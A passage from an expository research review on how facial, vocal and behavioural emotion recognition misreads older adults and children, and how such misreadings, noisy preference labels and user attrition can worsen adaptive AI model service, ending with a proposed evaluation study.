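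Wang tested five open models on FACES, the database Kim and colleagues had used. It contains 2,052 photographs of 171 adults who posed five emotions and a neutral face under identical studio conditions. The young group was aged 19 to 31 and the older group 69 to 80. The models combine three designs with two training datasets, RAF-DB and AffectNet, so a failure they all share is unlikely to come from a single design or dataset.

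All five models were less accurate on older faces than on young ones, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The main problem for the two models trained on AffectNet was older neutral faces. They recognized over 90% of the young neutral faces but only about 31% of the older ones, and labelled about 62% of the older ones sad or angry. The three models trained on RAF-DB mostly missed disgust, fear and anger instead. All five recognized happiness almost perfectly at every age.

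Errors on neutral faces probably matter most for an assistant, because people often keep a neutral face while they read. Suppose Harriet, who is 74, and her adult granddaughter each read 100 replies, keeping a neutral face for 90 and smiling at 10. At the AffectNet models' error rates, the software would label Harriet sad or angry about 56 times and her granddaughter at most nine times. Subtracting Harriet's average sadness and anger scores might remove much of this shift in baseline, but only if the assistant keeps the raw scores instead of just the label "sad".

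An assistant that asks Harriet when it is unsure might not ask often enough. For the three RAF-DB models, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 10 to 20 points on young faces and 18 to 33 points on older ones, probably because confidence fell less than accuracy did. The AffectNet models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy, with a difference of 3 to 6 points at every age.

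### Hard faces and faulty models

Some of the gap also appears when people, rather than recognition models, judge expressions. The 154 people who rated the FACES photographs chose the intended expression 85% of the time for young faces and 76% for older ones, a difference of 8.6 points before rounding. Older raters had no advantage on older faces.

Wang also built a simple classifier that had no information about skin and measured only how far points on the face had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. Trained separately on each age group, it was right 87.1% of the time on young faces and 78.8% on older ones. So older people's posed expressions do seem harder to tell apart.

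People and models did poorly on different expressions, so it would be misleading to subtract those 8 points from the models' 12 to 15 and attribute the difference to the software. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points. These scores exclude surprise, the models' seventh option, to match the raters' six options.

| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | People |
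|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

The AffectNet models misread 56% of the older adults' neutral faces that at least nine out of ten raters had recognized as neutral. People found those faces easy to read, so the errors are due to the models.

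To find out where in the models it lies, Wang refitted only their final layers. Most of a recognition network converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and the final layer converts these into an expression. Wang kept the features fixed and trained new final layers on FACES photographs of 36 people, either all young, all older or half of each, then tested the layers on photographs of other people from the database.

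| Model and training pictures | Young faces, as released | Older faces, as released | Older faces, new layer trained on young | Older faces, new layer trained on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 92.0% | 78.2% | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 89.2% | 77.5% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 77.7% | 62.6% | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 74.3% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 87.4% |
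| NLA, RAF-DB | 61.5% | 46.8% | 74.5% | 83.2% |

The gap between young and older people was 11 to 21 points with layers trained on young faces, and about 4 points or less with layers trained on older faces. The features therefore contain enough information to recognize older people's expressions, but the released final layers use it poorly. Training on half young and half older faces achieved 76% to 94% of the improvement, so a developer wouldn't need a separate model for older users.

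However, the fourth column shows that new layers trained only on young faces also did much better on older faces than the released layers did. Training on young faces alone produced about half or more of the total improvement. Much of the released models' trouble may therefore come from being tested on studio pictures after learning from web photographs. Wang acknowledges that either this mismatch or a shortage of older faces could explain why the released layers fail.

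### Wrinkles, muscles or training data

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gap: wrinkles can look like expressions, ageing muscles make expressions harder to recognize, and training data includes too few older people.

Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues (2015) argue in *Through a glass darkly* that wrinkles cause older faces to be misread. They asked 45 people to rate the emotions in neutral faces on scales from 0 to 6. The raters saw more anger in older faces than in young ones (1.28 against 0.85), and also more happiness (0.68 against 0.28). Recognition software also judged the older faces less neutral. Weak muscles are an unlikely cause, because nobody in the pictures was trying to express anything.

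Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021), in *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, argue that facial muscles matter more than wrinkles. They used a phone app's filters to make young faces look old and old faces look young, then asked 28 students to identify the expressions. In their simplest statistical model, estimated accuracy was about 86% for young faces, 84% for the same faces made to look old, and 76% for real older faces. Making the older faces look young lowered accuracy to 64%, though it should have raised it if wrinkles were the main problem. However, the filter may have erased creases that were part of the expressions, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's muscles.

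Direct measurements of older adults' expressions conflict. In *Functional decline in facial expression generation in older women*, Tanikawa, Takata and colleagues (2019) compared three-dimensional images of smiles and report a decline in older women (aged 55 to 65). But in *Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked 56 older and 113 younger adults to copy expressions, and software gave the older group higher scores for several movements, including raised cheeks and lip corners. The older group also scored higher when their faces were neutral. They may have been using more muscles, as the researchers suggest, or the software may have mistaken skin folds for movement.

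Wang's controls are evidence against weak expressions as the main cause of the gap. Among expressions of similar intensity, measured by how much the picture changed from the person's neutral face, the models still misread older people 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as younger people. Adjusting for lighting and exposure didn't remove the gap, nor did changing how tightly the software cropped the face. But cropping affected the RAF-DB models' accuracy more than age did. A looser crop lowered their accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 points, which is a concern for any assistant that relies on an ordinary webcam.

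Wang goes too far in also regarding the wrinkle explanation as contradicted. The geometry classifier does show that older faces are harder to classify even without information about skin, but it covered only the five emotions, not neutral faces, where the AffectNet models did worst. Wrinkles could still explain those errors, and they may be part of the training-data explanation rather than an alternative to it. If a model has seen creases between the brows mostly on young people who were frowning, it will tend to label any such crease a frown. With more neutral older faces in its training data, it could learn the difference.

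The best evidence that training data matters comes from Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*. They estimated the ages of people in AffectNet with software, then gave each picture a weight during training:

weight = N(smallest group) / N(picture's group)

Here N is the number of pictures, and a group is one expression at one age level, such as neutral faces of people over 60. If the smallest group had 100 pictures and another had 10,000, each picture in the larger group would count for a hundredth as much as each picture in the smallest.

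They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed expressions and false detections. In their best model, weighting raised the score for people over 60 from 0.753 to 0.814, mostly by reducing errors on neutral faces. The score for adults under 60 barely changed, so the gap fell from 0.092 to 0.038. Because the pictures and the network stayed the same, this tests the training-data explanation more directly than refitting a layer on studio photographs does.

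All this evidence has a narrow base. Kim and colleagues, Wang, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues all tested older faces from FACES, which includes only 57 older people. Grondhuis and colleagues also took their pictures from FACES, and they note that its faces are all white. The expressions are posed, and people who react spontaneously to a reply may look different. Wang's five models were all pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, which could have added to the age gap or hidden some of it. The labels are emotions rather than preferences, so a model with no age gap on FACES could still be wrong about what Harriet wants.

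Software found every face in the FACES studio photos, but it may miss faces outside a studio. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), which tested commercial detectors on degraded images, reports higher error rates for older people in every dataset and system. In one dataset, the odds of an error were 38% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. Older users may therefore have more missing signals as well as shifted baselines. Parkinson's disease and dementia, which become more common with age, cause other errors.

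### Older voices, reading glasses and slower hands

Many people's voices become quieter, rougher or less steady with age, and their speech slows. An AI assistant could mistake these changes for boredom or doubt. The evidence on whether current software does this is limited and mixed.

Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, in Danish and in English. A speech model placed each recording on a map of emotions, and the researchers measured how far it landed from the intended emotion. They found no significant difference between the age groups. But with 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations. The speakers were also acting, and some of the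 older group were in their fifties.

In *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) compared adult and elderly speakers of English, Mandarin and Cantonese. They concluded that different age groups require different speech features. Training on data from other groups still helped, so developers with few recordings of older people can supplement them with recordings from other groups.

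Older people also tend to read more slowly and to move a mouse more slowly, with more small corrections near the target. A system that treats time as evidence of liking can misread this slowness, as it can with people reading in a second language. Comparing each person only with their own average would correct much of the error. People who enlarge the text also have to scroll more to read the same number of words, which a system might mistake for interest. These errors are inferred, as there seem to be no published figures on how often assistants make them with older users.

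Pahl and colleagues found that the algorithms did worse on parts of the face that glasses covered. If Harriet puts on reading glasses only for long replies, the software may score her face differently for long and short replies even when her expression is the same. With a single personal baseline, the software would treat that difference as a sign of her preferences.

### Children's faces

Developers have sold expression-recognition software for education and other uses without showing that it works on children. *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems with Respect to Algorithm Performance* (Bryant and Howard, 2019) reports 2018 tests of eight commercial systems on five collections of children's pictures. Sighthound's system averaged 62% on the children and Microsoft's 59%, compared with 76% and 61% on adults in a separate study. Affectiva reported accuracy in the high nineties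 for key emotions, but its system averaged 49% on the children and returned no result for 15% of the pictures.

In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) ran a similar test on five open models trained on AffectNet. The table shows the models' accuracy on AffectNet's mostly adult pictures and on CAFE, a collection of 1,192 photographs of children aged 2 to 8. For the last column, the researchers trained a new final layer on photographs of some of the children and tested it on photographs of others.

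| Model | AffectNet | CAFE, as released | CAFE, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiEffLib | 67.5% | 63.7% | 91.0% |
| DDAMFN++ | 64.3% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
| EmoNet | 59.4% | 63.4% | 87.8% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 56.2% | 49.2% | 85.9% |
| LibreFace | 43.6% | 57.5% | 74.7% |

Two of the models did better on children, so the first two columns don't show a consistent penalty for them. The researchers acknowledge that the collections differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of age. Gaya-Morey and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions at every age. Before correction, their three models scored 0.74 to 0.78 on children and 0.83 to 0.84 on adults under 60. Weighting by age did little to improve the scores for children, and slightly lowered them in the model that improved most for older people.

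The models often labelled sad and angry children neutral, whereas they labelled neutral older adults sad or angry. An assistant with these weaknesses would fail to detect when children were unhappy and wrongly infer that older adults were. Weaker expressions could be one reason for the errors on children. *Emotion Classification of Children Expressions* (2024) cites a study by Rao and colleagues in which children's expressions were weaker and less distinct than adults'. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* reports that even Baby FaceReader 9, which is made for infants, could barely distinguish negative expressions from neutral ones, though it detected positive expressions fairly well.

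Open mouths cause another kind of error. In CAFE, the models Hallmen and colleagues tested were right 46% of the time when the child's mouth was open and 69% when it was closed. A gap of 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers allowed for the different mixes of expressions in the two sets. In about two-thirds of the errors on open mouths, the models wrongly answered "surprise". A child who reads under their breath or talks to a voice assistant has an open mouth much of the time. It is also hard to infer a preference from surprise, because both a delightful fact and a silly mistake can cause it.

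The models performed poorly on spontaneous video, which is closer to what an assistant would record. On one set of clips they scored 30% to 42%, when labelling every clip "happy" would have scored 34%. The models' ratings of how pleasant a feeling is, which resemble the "positive, 0.7" that an assistant might use, were also unreliable. EmoNet's agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 on AffectNet but only 0.22 on videos of children and 0.21 on videos of adults, so this problem isn't specific to children.

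The large gains in the last column of the table suggest the same remedy as Wang's experiment. Pictures of 10 to 25 children provided most of the improvement, and accuracy on adults fell by no more than 1.5 points. But when Hallmen and colleagues refitted the layer on three collections of children's pictures and tested it on a fourth, the models improved only slightly or got worse. Wang trained and tested within a single database, so the gains in that experiment may not transfer either. Refitting the layer on studio portraits of older people might therefore do little for Harriet at her kitchen table.

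Adults supplied the labels in most of these tests. A Japanese pilot study, *Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children*, compared software's scores for children's facial expressions with what the children said they felt after a comedy clip. Happy expressions and reported happiness correlated at 0.98 in children who had not experienced trauma. The study lists nine such children, but its p-value for this correlation (0.017) fits a sample of four. Among 25 children exposed to trauma in the 2011 earthquake, the correlation was −0.27. The samples are too small to support much, but the results are a reason not to assume that a child who looks happy feels happy.

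### Learning to hide a reaction

Children's expressions also change in meaning as they grow up. Bryant and Howard cite the psychologist Carolyn Saarni, who says children learn to express happiness, sadness and anger earlier than fear, surprise and disgust. Children also begin following display rules early. The preschoolers in Pamela Cole's gift experiment smiled politely, though their posture and remarks often revealed how they really felt.

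As children get better at hiding disappointment, those other cues probably become rarer. A smile that is fairly good evidence of pleasure at four could be evidence of displeasure at ten, and an assistant that learned the child's signals at four would misread it. What children learn also depends on where they grow up. According to *Emotion Classification of Children Expressions*, Lewis and colleagues found that Japanese children reported expressing less sadness, shame and pride than American children, but more embarrassment. It is unclear whether children also hide their feelings from an assistant to be polite.

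Young children have higher voices than adults, so software that associates high pitch with excitement might overestimate their enthusiasm. Borre and colleagues' youngest speakers were 15, so their result does not rule out this error in young children.

Children take less time to read a given text as their reading improves. Suppose Noah, who is seven, reads 60 words a minute in September and 90 in June. A 120-word reply takes him 120 seconds in September and 80 in June. If the assistant still compares him with his September average, it will mistake his improved reading for a loss of interest. A baseline that covers only the past few weeks would mostly avoid this error, but it would give the assistant less data about him.

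## When a misread reaction leads to worse service

People whose emotions are misread by software may not get worse service, though much of the criticism of emotion recognition assumes they do. If software mistakenly labels Harriet's resting face "sad", the assistant might ignore the label or compare her reactions only with one another, and her answers may be no worse. The effect on service depends on how the assistant uses the reading and on what service the person would have had otherwise.

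### Worse than what

A user's service can be compared with what other users get, or with what an assistant that never adapts would provide by giving everyone the same kind of reply. The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose an assistant that never adapts satisfies both Harriet and her granddaughter 70% of the time. If an adaptive one satisfies the granddaughter 85% of the time and Harriet 72%, Harriet gets worse service than her granddaughter, but neither is worse off than with the first assistant. If the adaptive one satisfies Harriet only 62% of the time, she is worse off by both comparisons, even though the average for the two users has risen from 70% to 73.5%.

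A developer could also build an assistant that learns only from explicit feedback. It would never misread a face, but most users would tell it very little. An adaptive assistant could therefore serve most people better and still serve someone like Ines worse, because it would misread her polite smiles.

### How much a weak signal costs

Suppose Ines likes 80% of short replies and 50% of long ones. A channel reads each reaction correctly with probability q, and its errors are symmetric, so it mistakes liking for disliking as often as the reverse. The system then records her as liking 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of the short replies and half of the long ones. The difference it sees is:

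recorded difference = (2q − 1) × real difference

If q is 0.6, the real gap of 30 percentage points appears as a gap of 6. Random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as many reactions. In general, the data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(2q − 1)².

| Accuracy of the channel (q) | Share of the real difference that remains | Data needed, compared with perfect readings |
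|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 64% | 28% | 13 times |
| 60% | 20% | 25 times |
| 55% | 10% | 100 times |

If an assistant that reads every reaction correctly needs 40 replies to learn a preference, a user who gets ten replies a day waits four days. The wait rises to about six days when q is 0.9 and to 100 days when q is 0.6.

The same factor appears in the theory of training language models. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied direct preference optimization when a fraction ε of the preference labels are randomly reversed. They proved that their corrected version of the method keeps the gap between the trained model and the best possible one to at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Since ε is 1 − q, keeping that limit constant again takes 1/(2q − 1)²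 times as many labels. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that the errors are random.

While the system is still learning, a user with a weak signal gets the default replies, and so does a user with a missing signal if the system ignores missing readings. Both get worse service than users whom the system reads well, but no worse than they would get from an assistant that never adapts.

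### Trusting a weak signal too much

The user loses out if the assistant overestimates its accuracy. Suppose 75% of users prefer short replies. An assistant that always gives short replies suits 75% of them, while one that follows a single reaction, read correctly 60% of the time, suits only 60%. A better-designed assistant would weigh the reaction against the overall preference for short replies. Even after a reaction that suggests "long", the chance that the user prefers short replies is still two in three, so the assistant should keep its replies short. But if it treated its readings as 90% accurate, it would calculate that chance as only one in four and switch to long replies.

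In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found evidence that overconfidence does this kind of damage. They studied β, the number that Candon's pizza robot used to decide how far to trust each kind of feedback. In simulated navigation tasks, setting β too high led the system to pursue the wrong goals, while setting it too low did much less harm. They also proved that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the system assigns to that choice under the person's true goals falls exponentially as β rises, so the system becomes more certain that the mistake was deliberate.

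Fitting β to feedback about known goals helped, even when the simulated people had systematic biases missing from the model. The calibration used only four known goals and five pieces of feedback on each.

The table also allows a rough comparison of reactions with ratings. Suppose a user reacts to all 50 replies but rates only one, and always rates truthfully. If q is 0.6, the 50 reactions are as informative as about two ratings, so the assistant learns more from them than from the one rating. If q is 0.55, they are only as informative as half a rating. The reactions and the rating are equally informative when q is about 0.57. This assumes independent errors, which favors the reactions.

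### Fixed thresholds

A shifted baseline may do no harm at all. Suppose the software scores everything on Harriet's face 0.3 too low.

| Reply | Harriet's real reaction | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Long | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Short replies win by 0.3 in both columns, because subtracting one score from the other removes the error. An assistant that compares two replies for the same user would therefore serve Harriet as well as anyone, provided the shift stays constant. (It would not if she put on reading glasses only for the long ones.)

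An assistant that counts every score below zero as a complaint would record that Harriet dislikes both short and long replies. If it changes style after each complaint, it will alternate between the two indefinitely. She would be better off with an assistant that always gave short replies.

A threshold can also hide dissatisfaction. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) give the example of a search engine that counts a click as successful if the user stays on the page for 30 seconds. If developers chose that figure by observing younger people, older people who read more slowly might stay that long on pages that did not help them. The developers would then have no reason to improve those results, whereas a face that looks sad at rest could lead an assistant to make changes the user doesn't need.

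### Growing certain of the wrong answer

With a reversed signal, more data makes the service worse. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that Ines prefers short or long replies, and treats each reading of her reactions as 80% reliable. Because of her polite smiles, only 40% of its readings are correct. After 25 reactions, it will have read about 15 as favouring long replies and 10 as favouring short ones. Each reading multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, in the direction it favours. The five extra readings for "long" therefore give odds of 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of long replies, which she doesn't want. After 100 reactions, the odds are about a trillion to one.

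Giving the readings less weight only slows this down. If the assistant treated its readings as 60% accurate, the odds after 25 reactions would still favor the wrong conclusion by about 8 to 1.

Occasional ratings might not help Ines enough either. Over 50 replies, about ten more of her reactions point in the wrong direction than in the right one. A rating that the system treats as 99% reliable multiplies the odds by 99, which offsets between three and four of those extra reactions. She would therefore have to rate about three replies in every 50 just to keep the assistant undecided. This leaves her worse off than with an assistant that used her ratings alone, and she may well be worse off than with one that never adapted.

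### When a tenth of users smile at what they dislike

Pooling data makes this problem harder to see. Suppose 90% of users smile when a reply pleases them and 10% smile when it displeases them, with equally strong smiles. Count a smile as +1 and its absence as −1, and count liking and disliking in the same way. The best single weight for predicting liking from smiling is then:

0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

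An assistant that uses this weight to personalize its replies will always give one user in ten what they dislike, even though the developer sees a strong relationship and predictions that are right for the other nine.

The result is different if the developer uses the smiles as labels to train one assistant for everybody. Suppose the majority prefers short replies. The table shows what share of the labels would favour short replies, depending on what the minority wants.

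| What the minority prefers | Labels favouring short replies, if the system read everyone correctly | Labels favouring short replies, as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 100% | 90% |
| Long replies | 90% | 100% |

In the top row, the misreading does no harm, because the majority's labels still lead the assistant to give the short replies that everybody wants. In the bottom row, the minority would have been outvoted anyway, but the misreading also removes its disagreement from the labels. A developer who saw 10% of labels favouring long replies might offer a setting for length, but has no reason to if every label favours short ones.

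Standard corrections for noisy labels can make things worse for the minority. A developer who knows that a tenth of the labels are wrong could use the method from Chowdhury and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues also used to train models on their predicted preferences. In this simple case, the method divides the weight of 0.8 by 2q − 1, which is also 0.8, and so restores it to 1. That is right if the errors fall on random replies, but here they all come from the same people, so their smiles at bad replies now count fully as approval.

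A more promising method estimates the chance of an error separately for each label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a version in which training ignores a label if that chance is 50% and learns the opposite preference if it is higher. However, the reversal happens mainly while the model is still uncertain. If the model is already confident that the recorded label is right, it gives the label almost no weight. A model that had first learned what a smile means for the majority might therefore disregard Ines's smiles instead of reinterpreting them, which would still be an improvement for her.

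### Users who leave or hide their reactions

Badly served users may also stop using the assistant, and then the next version learns less about them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this with a simple rule:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's errors for that group rise. Suppose 900 new users from a majority and 100 from a minority join every month, and that 90% of the majority's existing users stay each month but only 70% of the minority's. The assistant will eventually have 9,000 majority users and about 333 minority users. The minority will then be under 4% of the people it learns from, even though they are 10% of the people who try it. If developers then retrain the assistant to minimize its average error, it will probably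 serve the minority even worse.

A gap can develop between groups that start out roughly equal. In one of the researchers' simulations, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Chance differences then skewed the training towards one group, and in most runs the other lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The researchers also tested the idea on people, using software that suggests the next word. Crowd workers copied out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers compared average-error training with a method that puts extra weight on the examples a model handles worst and doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. For the African-American English tweets, that method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing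 to continue from 70% to 85%, while the other group did slightly worse. The researchers collected 1,000 responses but did not track real users over time. Instead, they simulated the long-run effects from what people said they would do.

The remedy may not work for users whose signals are reversed. It finds neglected users by looking for large errors in how the system serves them, but when Ines smiles at a bad reply, the system records a success instead of an error.

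Some people may stay and hide their reactions instead, for example by covering the camera or smiling on purpose to get better replies. They still count as users, but the data no longer includes their real reactions, which could make a failing system look better. If a channel is 80% accurate for 90 users and 50% accurate for ten, its average is 77%. Once the ten cover their cameras, the average over the remaining data rises to 80%.

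Developers should decide what to equalize across groups based on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that equal average error keeps the groups' shares stable if people leave because of errors, while other common fairness rules can let one group shrink. If people who stutter abandon a voice assistant because it interrupts them, giving them answers as accurate as everyone else's would not keep them.

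### Audits of search engines and recommenders

Search engines and recommenders have learned from behaviour for much longer than assistants have, so researchers have been able to compare how well these systems serve different groups. None of the audits below involves faces or voices.

Mehrotra and colleagues examined two weeks of searches by 4 million United States users of Microsoft's Bing in February 2016. They measured satisfaction in four ways, including clicks that led to over 30 seconds on a page and how often people reworded a search. On all four, older users seemed clearly more satisfied than younger ones. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared people who had typed the same query, seen the same results and ended on the same page, because older and younger people had mostly been searching for different things.

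Two other methods, which covered a wider range of searches, still showed slightly higher satisfaction among older users, but no gap between men and women. The researchers suspect that the remaining age difference comes from something they did not model, possibly reading time. The audit may therefore have counted slow reading as satisfaction. The researchers also excluded anyone whose search history suggested a different age group or gender from the one they had reported. This removed false registrations, but probably also people whose searches are unusual for their age. A system trained on typical behaviour might serve those people worst.

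Recommenders show clearer gaps. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found that accuracy differed between demographic groups in two datasets and was not always higher for the larger group. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the work with 358,868 users of the music site Last.fm and 6,040 people who had rated films on MovieLens. They hid a fifth of the artists or films that each test user had chosen and checked how highly the recommender ranked them. Its performance declined steadily with users' age and was lower for women than for men, although the gender gap was not significant on every measure.

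How much people used the service predicted the quality of their recommendations better than any demographic trait did. On Last.fm, 24% of users aged 34 or over were in the lightest of seven usage bands, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. Neophytou and colleagues describe a possible vicious cycle in which poor recommendations discourage use and light use leads to poorer recommendations. They cannot tell from their data whether the poor recommendations or the light use came first. They also excluded about 10% of Last.fm users for having listened to too few artists, so the people most affected by such a cycle may be missing from the data.

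People gave the ratings in the film data deliberately, and the gaps appeared there too, so service can be unequal even when no reaction is misread. Replacing a camera with rating buttons would stop an assistant from misreading Ines's smile, but it would not guarantee that she was served as well as other users are.

### Wrong models of how people behave

Theorists have separately studied how wrong a system's conclusions about what people want can be when its model of their behaviour is slightly wrong. An assistant that assumes people smile at what they like has such a model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both a pessimistic and an optimistic result.

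The pessimistic result is that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences. But their proof places the error exactly on the actions the system happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. The optimistic result is that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the error in the preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models reliably lead to better inferences. Their experiments agreed with this. They used simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, and recordings of ten real people trying to land a spacecraft in a video game.

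The condition rules out behaviour that becomes less likely and then more likely again as someone's liking increases. Someone who smiles politely at bad replies, keeps a straight face at adequate ones and smiles with pleasure at excellent ones violates it. The reassuring result therefore doesn't cover the people for whom an assistant most needs it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure can give a small distance between two sets of preferences that rank every option in opposite order. Using a measure based on rankings, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. They also cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system which favours the simplest overall explanation can't learn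 both a person's preferences and how that person acts on them from the same data. Ines's smiles pose the same problem, because she could be smiling because she likes long replies or smiling politely although she dislikes them.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of simulated irrational behaviour and found that using the wrong model of the behaviour did far more damage than the irrationality itself. If this carries over to facial expressions, a person who rounds their lips in pleasure could get service as good as anyone's from an assistant that interpreted the expression correctly. However, all of this work concerns choices and actions in simple tasks, not reactions to a reply.

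### From real reactions to results

Two studies tracked how a system behaved after interpreting people's real reactions. Cui and colleagues had ten new people watch the simulated taxi while it learned from their faces. For nine of them, the taxi ended up earning more than one driving at random, and for seven, it correctly identified the reward ranking needed to drive well. The few failures could mean that some faces were harder for the system to read, but with ten people and one session each, they could also be due to chance. The researchers did not compare groups of people.

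In IFLLM, the best average improvement also included many worse answers. Compared with a system that had not learned from reactions, the models trained on labels from mouse movements answered 54% of the test questions better and 42% worse. With the workers' stated choices as labels, the figures were 50% and 46%. These percentages count questions rather than people, but a user who mostly asks the kind of question that got worse answers would have been better off without the training.

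A small check compared the language model's scores with human ratings, using 30 questions and one of the eight trained models. Both the language model and the human raters judged that training on mouse and gaze data had improved the answers. The language model rated training on text-based predictions as an equal improvement, but the human raters thought it had made the answers worse. The raters were not the people whose reactions had supplied the labels, so even this check does not show whether people the system had misread got better or worse answers.

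## Evaluations that could detect the gap

If an assistant served Harriet or Ines badly, its developers probably wouldn't notice from its average accuracy. Medical screening provides an example. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two models on 1,152 patients to detect sleep apnea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. Only one used each patient's sex and age group.

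| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The extra information lowered error overall but raised it for young men and older women. Sorting patients by sex alone would have hidden this, because error fell for women overall and for men overall. Sorting by age alone would also have hidden it. The increase among young men amounts to only one or two patients, although the researchers report the same effects on test data.

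Reporting performance separately for each group is called *disaggregated evaluation*. It is uncommon in facial expression research. Georgiou and colleagues found that most benchmarks in the field mainly measure recognition performance, and fewer assess calibration or differences between demographic groups.

### Labels that the datasets lack

Researchers can't break down results by group if they don't know who is in the data. Of the 15 collections of everyday expressions that Georgiou and colleagues list, 13 have no figure for how many people they contain. AffectNet, one of the largest, has no age labels.

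Researchers often use software to estimate missing demographic labels. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) did this and found few children or older people in any dataset. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) also used software to estimate demographic traits, and lists this as a limitation. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion-recognition software behind an art installation and assessed it with a published checklist. The original data had too little information about race and age to assess fairness, so they also used software-generated labels. If such software misjudges unusual faces, it will misclassify some of the people the evaluation is about.

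Human annotators can do better for traits that affect how a face looks. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of faces in a popular test collection, and found that software detected Black people's faces notably less often. But nobody can tell from a photograph where a person grew up or whether they are autistic or dyslexic, so researchers have to ask, which usually means recruiting new participants.

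### A study with three assistants

IFLLM shows that researchers can record people's reactions to replies together with their stated choices. To find out whether misreadings lead to worse service, a study would also have to let the same people use assistants that adapt in different ways. It could have five steps:

1. Recruit each group on purpose, for example older adults, autistic adults and people with facial palsy, along with comparison groups of similar age and computer experience. Nobody should be turned away because the camera can't track them.
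2. Record each person's reactions to pairs of replies to their own questions. On a later screen, ask which reply they preferred. The system must infer the preference from the reactions alone.
3. Test the system only on people whose data did not help to train it.
4. Give each person three assistants in random order, for perhaps two weeks each. One adapts to nonverbal feedback, one adapts to explicit feedback and one does not adapt.
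5. Ask after randomly chosen replies whether the user got what they wanted, using the same question for all three assistants.

Step 2 separates reading from choosing because moving the pointer towards a button would give away the answer. The order and position of the replies should also be randomised. Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one. When workers saw one reply at a time, 70% of their judgements favoured the current reply over the previous one.

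In step 4, all three assistants should look alike, show the same rating buttons and keep the camera on. Otherwise, people might behave differently with one assistant just because its camera was on. The researchers should also erase what each assistant has learned before the next one starts.

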